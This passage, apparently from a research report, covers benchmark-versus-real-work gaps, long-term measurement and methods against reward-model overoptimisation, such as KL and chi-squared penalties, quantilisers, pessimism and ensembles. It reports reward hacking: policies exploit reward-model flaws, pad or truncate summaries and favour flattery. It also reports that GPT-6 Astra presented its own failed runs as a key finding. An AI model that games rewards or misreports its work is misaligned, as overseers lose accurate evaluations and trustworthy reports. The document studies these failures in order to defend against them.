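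The share fit to merge also leaves out the value of a partly finished patch. METR estimated that patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time people took to do the tasks themselves. That suggests a saving of up to 52 minutes per patch, but the estimate is rough and excludes the time spent instructing the agent and finding the faults. In a randomised trial that included these projects, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The trial measured time to completion, so it is better evidence of net value than either the tests or the reviewers' estimates.

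METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

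METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. This narrowed the gap between the share of issues that passed the automatic tests and the share with an approved patch from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI-written patches as about human ones.

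The gap may also have widened by about 10 points a year, but that estimate depends on which models METR includes. Approval rates rose substantially between some of the older and newer models, so although test scores overstated progress, the gap isn't evidence that the code got worse. METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

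The 68% figure also affects how many reviews are needed. If reviewers approve 68% of good patches and reject all bad ones, a fall in the share of good patches from 50% to 48% appears as a fall in the approval rate from 34% to 32.6%. Detecting that fall takes almost twice as many reviews as it would if reviewers made no errors. Expert judgement can be less biased than a test suite and still be too noisy to reveal a small change.

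### Benchmark leaders at everyday work

Later models show a similar difference between benchmark scores and work that people would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of results from many benchmarks.

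An index can hide differences because it averages them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the previous versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Tasks that draw mainly on one ability can therefore reveal differences between two models with nearly equal overall scores.

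Grading real work on a small set of tasks leaves a wide margin of error. Epoch's previous round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models varied across those tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be about 20, so a 15-point lead could be chance.

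A model's ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. A company choosing a model would learn more by grading the candidates on a random sample of its own work.

The percentage of criteria an output meets doesn't measure its value. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%, although people would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a small limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like that can meet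 many of the criteria and still mislead a reader.

The value of an output can jump once it needs no repair. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, counts a project as a success only if human evaluators judge the AI's finished work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark appeared. Each success replaces work that someone had paid for, so its monetary value is much easier to estimate than that of a share of criteria met.

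### Waiting for the real outcome

Sometimes the best independent measure is what people do months later. Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, and showing more ads may appear to raise revenue in a short test. But people who see many poor ads learn to ignore all ads, a habit called *ads blindness*.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this learning at Google. Simply running a test for longer did not work, because the immediate effect of extra advertisements changed with the seasons and with other system updates. These changes could be larger than the slow change in people's habits.

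Researchers kept two randomly chosen groups fixed for several months and showed one of them more advertisements. At the end, they showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had experienced earlier.

This method gives no answer until the test is over, so they added a comparison they could make every day. Each day they drew a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the standard number of advertisements, and showed that group the higher number for one day. The long-term group saw the same advertisements that day but had been seeing the higher number for months. The difference between the two groups showed how much people's habits had changed by that day.

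Suppose, using invented figures, that extra advertisements raise clicks by 5% at once, but people gradually become 8% less likely to click, following an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days. After two weeks, clicks would still be 3.3% above normal, though they would eventually settle at 3.4% below. But the daily comparison between the experienced group and a fresh one would already show that people had become 1.7% less likely to click.

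In the real experiments, how strongly people reacted depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute this to the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for these long-term effects. It later halved the number of search advertisements on mobile phones over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

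These experiments identified people by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. People who delete their cookies drop out of the experiments, so the results might reflect only those who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to explain the pattern, because it would not account for the link with advertising quality. The experiments also did not measure how advertisers responded.

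Because each study took about three months, the researchers built a model that predicts long-term effects from measures available in a short test. The model makes later decisions much faster, but its prediction is itself a new proxy. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system but was much harder to apply to changes in page design, so new kinds of change still need long experiments.

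### How a held-out measure wears out

A team that grades twenty checkpoints on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the best one will probably overestimate it, as the optimizer's curse implies. Russo and Zou (2016), in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, limit the average overestimate to

σ√(2I).

Here σ describes the sampling error in each score. For a success rate on n independent questions, σ is at most 0.5/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the sampled scores and the team's choice. It measures how strongly chance variation in the scores could have influenced the choice.

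For each version, the proof compares the usual distribution of its score with the distribution when the team chooses it. The means of the two distributions differ by at most σ√(2·KL), by the same inequality that Aouad and colleagues used to bound reward gains. Averaged over all the versions the team might choose, the KL divergence is at most I, which gives the result.

If the team decides before seeing any scores, I is zero and there is no bias. If it picks from m versions that already exist, I is at most log m, which limits the overestimate to 3.9 points for 20 versions and 4.4 points for 50.

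The limit rises much faster if each result influences what the team builds next. Suppose the team makes 50 changes in turn, keeping each one only if the score improves. Each yes-or-no result can add up to one bit, or 0.69 nats, so the total, I, can reach about 35 nats, which raises the limit to 13 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but the team can no longer rule out that most of a ten-point improvement came from fitting its 1,000 questions. Four times as many questions would halve the limit.

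Fresh questions give an unbiased estimate of the final score, but they do not remove errors in the measure itself. If a hidden test suite ignores running time, choosing the versions that do best on it may favour slow programs, however many new problems the team adds. To check for this, the team needs a different kind of measure that it does not use for selection.

Benchmarks can also become less reliable when their answers become public. Several of METR's agents in the 2025 comparison found the original programmers' solutions online, and METR excluded those attempts. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified an inadequate measure of frontier progress, partly because of such contamination. More broadly, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November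 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### When another label is not worth buying

Net value must also account for the cost of labels. In the worked example, a company that followed the proxy to step 400 would end up $1,000 better off than at the start. Measuring and stopping at step 300 would leave it $5,000 better off, before paying for the 4,000 labels this requires. At $1 each, the labels cost as much as they save, but at ten cents each, measuring is clearly worthwhile. The pilots behind HedgeTune and SPLIT, the methods for planning repeated attempts, also have to save more than they cost.

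The company could grade only 250 questions per checkpoint, which would cut the bill to $1,000 but double the width of the intervals. It can also start with a small batch and add labels only while more labels might change its decision. However, if it checks after every batch and stops as soon as an interval looks favourable, it will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

To see how much more certainty is worth, suppose the company has reached step 300 and has to choose between that model and the one from step 200. The later model appears to be better by one point, worth m = $1,000, with a standard error of s = $1,095. Without other evidence, there is about an 18% chance that the earlier model is really the better one. The average benefit of knowing for certain is

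s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. This comes to about $107, so at $1 a label even a perfect answer would not justify more than 107 further labels. If the model were going to answer ten million questions instead of 100,000, the same uncertainty would be worth about $10,700 to resolve, and several thousand more labels could pay for themselves.

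## Which methods limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Developers can limit how much they optimise a flawed score, or make the score harder to exploit. Limiting optimisation also holds back real improvements, and making the score harder to exploit takes labels, extra models or people's time.

To compare the methods, suppose that 89.9% of a model's answers are ordinary, 10% are good and 0.1% are tricks that exploit flaws in the reward model. Good answers have a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0. The reward model scores ordinary answers 0, good answers 1 and tricks 2. A random answer has an average true value of 0.10. A policy that maximises the score produces only tricks, so its average true value is 0.

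### The KL penalty

The usual method is the KL penalty, with weight β. Its solution reweights the starting policy's answers by e^(score/β), which researchers call *exponential tilting*. In the example, the best setting is β = 0.29, which multiplies the odds of a good answer relative to an ordinary one by about 30, and the odds of a trick by about 900. The policy then gives good answers 63% of the time and tricks 19%. At β = 0.1, over 99% of its answers are tricks.

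The method assumes that the proxy is reliable near the starting policy and that β reflects how quickly the proxy gets worse further away. Developers can't work out the right β from the proxy or the KL divergence, so they need some independent scores to choose it. With heavy-tailed rewards, even a strict KL limit can allow an enormous proxy reward with no true gain.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, describes experiments in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

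Drawing answers from the exact tilted policy is impractical, because making the probabilities add up to one involves a sum over every possible text. Khalaf and colleagues approximate it without any training. Their *best-of-Poisson* method draws one answer plus a random number of others, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If u is an answer's rank from 0 to 1, the chance that all the answers rank below u is u·e^(μ(u−1)), so the winner's rank has density

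(1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)).

For the same average rank, this policy is at most 0.007 nats further from the starting policy than the exact solution is. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths by changing μ instead of training a new model for each. This requires generating an average of μ + 1 answers per question, and the developer still has to find the μ at which true value peaks.

### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

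*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Optimisation can break even a high initial correlation. In the invented example, the correlation starts at 0.98, but the policy with the highest proxy score is worse than the starting policy.

Their remedy is a penalty based on the *χ² divergence*. This is the average, under the starting policy, of (ρ − 1)², where ρ is the number of times more often the new policy produces a given behaviour. To see why it helps, scale the true reward T and the proxy P so that both have mean zero and standard deviation one under the starting policy. If their correlation is r, then

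P = rT + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is the part of the proxy unrelated to T, also with standard deviation one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of E by at most √χ². Therefore

gain in T ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

If the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and the proxy gains one standard deviation at a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward has gained at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can estimate r by labelling only the starting policy's behaviour.

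When a policy makes rare behaviour common, KL divergence grows slowly and χ² divergence grows very fast. If a policy raises the share of outputs that are tricks from one in 1,000 to a half, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats and the χ² divergence is about 250. If the share had started at one in a million, the figures would be 6.2 nats and about 250,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence over whole sequences of events instead of separate actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the individual actions but can push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

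The table compares the results on a scale where 0 is the true reward of the starting policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Environment | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −4,080 | 70 | 84 |
| Pandemic | −180 | 1 | 11 |
| Insulin | −1,800 | −3 | 86 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | −130 | 18 | 124 |

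The 124 is possible because training on the true reward does not always find the best policy. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty prevented a large loss but gave up 89% of the available gain. A KL penalty on the situations reached did somewhat better there, at 21. In an experiment with language models, the gold reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

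These figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would probably do worse. Penalising whole courses of events also requires training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

### Choosing at random from the top

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation pressure by ranking actions from a trusted distribution by proxy score and picking at random from the top fraction q. The distribution could be, for example, the actions a person might take. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

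Let D(a) be an action's probability under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden harm of an action and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, wherever the harm lies and however badly the proxy misjudges it.

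Suppose the plans that a company's staff might choose have scores spread evenly between $0 and $50,000, and one plan in 10,000 causes a hidden loss of $1 million. Copying the staff gives an average score of $25,000 and an expected hidden loss of $100. With q = 0.1, the average score rises to $47,500 and the expected loss is at most $1,000. With q = 0.01, the score rises only another $2,250, while the limit on the loss rises to $10,000. The guaranteed value is

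50,000(1 − q/2) − 100/q,

which is highest at q = 0.063. A system that simply maximised the score might choose the harmful plan every time.

Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, but a quantiliser gets a higher score for the same guarantee. Answers chosen at random from the top 10% rank at the 95th percentile on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

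Which method gives the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the part of the value missing from the proxy can be. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisers give the best guarantee when this missing part has an upper limit but no lower one. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the trusted distribution or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same framework, adds that copying is also best when the scores vary too little to justify the extra risk.

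Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If a harm depends on two choices, choosing each from its top tenth can make the harm 100 times as likely, and with ten such choices the factor can reach ten billion. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution often have very good or very bad results.

The limit applies to benefits as well. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles but not in the way people do, so it usually fails when it imitates a person. If it succeeds once in a million attempts at imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000, even though the system could solve every puzzle.

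Carey tested quantilisers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. They beat reinforcement learning trained on the proxy in all three. But only one quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation, in a task where a simulated leg learned to hop. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, even pinball, the only one that met the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, but Carey's were neural networks trained on a sample of the best demonstrations.

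### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why best-of-n gets worse as n grows. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the starting policy's answers. Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the average squared error on the answers it selects can be n times as large, and the typical error √n times as large. Let C measure how much more likely a much better policy makes its answers than the starting policy does. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of that better policy by at most about

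C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to be among them, and the second grows because more draws increase exposure to the reward model's errors. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the minimum is about 0.22, at 217 answers. The best possible guarantee for any method is of order ε√C, or 0.04 here. Best-of-n can match it in some cases, but not in general.

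The difficulty is that n controls both how many answers the system searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call *inference-time pessimism*:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ, where λ makes the weights average one.
3. Go through the answers in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

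These weights give the best policy under a penalty of β times half the χ² divergence. With β fixed, drawing more answers brings the results closer to this policy without increasing the optimisation pressure. Quality can still fall a little as the number of answers grows, but never below a guaranteed level. When scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten answers. Using the same technique to draw from the KL-penalised policy can take more than 20,000.

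The next table applies four of these methods to the example with tricks. The last column shows the result if the developer sets β or q ten times too low, or n ten times too high.

| Method | Best setting | True value at best setting | True value at ten times the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-n | n = 44 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| χ² penalty | β = 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
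| Quantiliser | q = 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The KL penalty does badly in this example because tricks score twice as much as good answers. If tricks scored only 1.1, the penalty would reach 0.98 at its best setting. The example also favours all four methods because the tricks are rare. None of the methods would help much if the reward model overrated an answer that the starting policy already gave half the time.

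In real tests, pessimism helped mainly by protecting against weak reward models. Huang and colleagues compared pessimism, their method, with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using four reward models. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism because the researchers chose the best β for each case but did not tune n.

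Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too conservative because it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar answers that the reward model probably overrates from those that are really better. Their alternative, *caution*, lowers the scores of individual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are less accurate on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score before choosing the best one.

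They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also used it on two other problem sets. Each cell in the table gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

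With caution, accuracy on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak as the number of candidates grew, according to Yu and colleagues' table, although their text says it kept rising. Without caution, it fell 7.7 points. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model, so using the reward model made the results worse.

Part of caution's benefit may come from penalising unusual formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the final line that the instructions required, which would make it look unusual. Caution relies on familiar answers being safer, so it can reject an excellent but unusual solution and accept a mistake that looks normal. It requires a modest amount of extra computing, roughly one more evaluation of each answer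 by a model the size of the reward model. Most of the tests used one older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a better one might make fewer errors for caution to correct.

### Asking several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces independent errors, but one very high score can still give a bad answer a high average. More cautious versions take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. They rely on at least one model giving a low score to the bad answers that the others overrate.

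Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensemble raised the final gold reward by about 75% compared with a single model when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and by about 30% when the labels were clean. Taking the lowest of the five scores or penalising disagreement between the models prevented any decline, while simple averaging still led to a decline when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss in performance.

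Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different original models disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and conversations. Reward models from the same original model were more likely to share mistakes, so ensembles built from different original models worked better. These ensembles also take far more compute, because each member needs its own initial training.

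Even these ensembles did not end reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused standard answer formats. All the reward models favoured these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Suppose each model's error is a shared bias b plus an independent part with standard deviation s. Averaging k models leaves b unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to s/√k, which is a 55% cut with five models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for optimised policies, which converge on the policy that is best for the biased average. Rubric dropout has a similar weakness, because a shortcut that satisfies most of the criteria still scores well when a few are removed.

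Five reward models also take up to five times the memory and scoring time of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes avoiding this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

### Caps, targets and new judgements

A developer can also *cap* the reward, so that scoring above some level adds no reward. In the example with tricks, capping scores at 1 removes the tricks' advantage over good answers. Strong optimisation pressure then produces 99% good answers and 1% tricks, even with a KL penalty. But the developer has to know the level above which a higher score no longer indicates a better answer. If some excellent answers deserved a 2, a cap of 1 would remove the incentive to find them.

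A reader of *When to use quantilization* applied the idea to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. If teachers get a bonus for reaching a pass mark, rather than one that rises with scores, good teachers are confident of passing and have little reason to teach to the test. Weak teachers still have a reason to, so the pass mark reduces teaching to the test but doesn't eliminate it.

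When a reward has several components, each can have its own target score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. The developer first trains policies without a KL penalty and finds the proxy score at which an independent evaluator's ratings peak. The developer then trains a new policy to reach that score while staying close to the starting policy. During this training, the weight on each component rises while the component's score is below its target and falls once the score is above it.

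Setting a target for each component of the score prevents training from pushing a component higher after it has stopped helping. But to find the targets, the developer has to overoptimise several policies on purpose and grade them. The targets may also move when the data, the policy or another component changes. The 2025 paper used the lowest target from several runs, which is safer but gives up gains in runs that would have peaked later.

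Targets can also be minimum requirements. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. A minimum safety score, for example, stops the system from sacrificing measured safety to become more helpful, but the system can still meet the threshold by exploiting flaws in the safety score. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty to specifying the right constraints.

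Reward models go out of date as the policy changes, so developers can collect new preference data. People judge the policy's latest answers, and the developer retrains the reward model on those judgements. This would catch the policy's tricks for raising its score once they became common enough to appear in a sample. The answers have to be new, and the reward model has to learn from them. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the judge compared fresh answers throughout training but never changed, and the policy's quality still fell.

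Gao and colleagues predicted that new reward models would raise the highest achievable gain, but left repeated rounds to future work. Each round requires people to produce new labels, which delays training. New labels won't correct a preference that the labellers share, such as a liking for flattery.

### Limiting pressure or repairing the proxy

The main objection to all the limits is that they give up real gains, and in some cases the evidence supports it. The best penalty in the pandemic simulation missed 79% of the available improvement, and Karwowski and colleagues' geometric stopping rule lost up to 44% of the true reward on average. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want a policy to move away from its starting point when they can be confident the change is an improvement.

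The value of a limit depends on how large a loss it prevents. In the insulin simulation, training without a penalty lost 18 times as much as training on the true reward could have gained, so a developer who cannot check the results should accept a strict limit. A developer who can easily grade checkpoints needs a limit less, because they will notice a decline before it gets large.

A better proxy makes it safe to push further. In the bound from *Correlated Proxies*, the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the square-root factor from 0.60 to 0.31, so the policy can move further with the same guarantee. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data, so a developer can combine ensembles with a better proxy.

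The value of a repair also depends on the limit already in place. If the reward model learned to score tricks at zero, strong optimisation would produce only good answers, with a true value of 1. A developer using the best KL penalty would gain 0.37, but one using the best quantiliser would gain only 0.01 and should probably spend the money on something else.

Optimisation can make a reward model's errors easier to find. A reviewer reading a random sample of the starting policy's answers would read about 1,000 before finding a trick, whereas one in ten of the highest-scoring 1% is a trick. A developer can therefore over-optimise on purpose in a test setting, label the resulting answers and use them to correct the reward model before training the policy that people will use.

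*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training a reward model to give low scores to answers that were selected for their high scores, while still fitting the human preference data. This requires no new labels, but the reward model may also learn to underrate selected answers that deserved their high scores.

Repairs are never complete because, as Yu and colleagues argue, collecting good answers is much easier than listing every way to exploit a score. It is sensible to start with a strict limit on optimisation, then use the labelling budget on high-scoring answers, and loosen the limit only while independent scores keep rising.

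| Method | Information needed | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Some independent scores to set β | Large moves away from the starting policy | Rare answers with very high false scores |
| χ² penalty | Correlation of proxy and true reward under the starting policy | Rare behaviour becoming common | Errors in behaviour that is already common |
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution and an estimate of its hidden harm | Extreme choices that maximise the score | Harm that is common in the trusted distribution or builds up over several choices |
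| Inference-time pessimism | Some independent scores to set β | Best-of-n getting worse with more candidates | Little gain when the reward model is weak |
| Caution | Typical questions and answers | Unfamiliar answers with inflated scores | Mistakes that look familiar |
| Ensemble | Several reward models that make different errors | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models share |
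| Caps and targets | The level at which each score stops being informative | Pushing a score beyond that level | Tricks that reach the target |
| New preference data | Repeated judgements of the latest answers | A reward model that is out of date | Errors that the labellers share |
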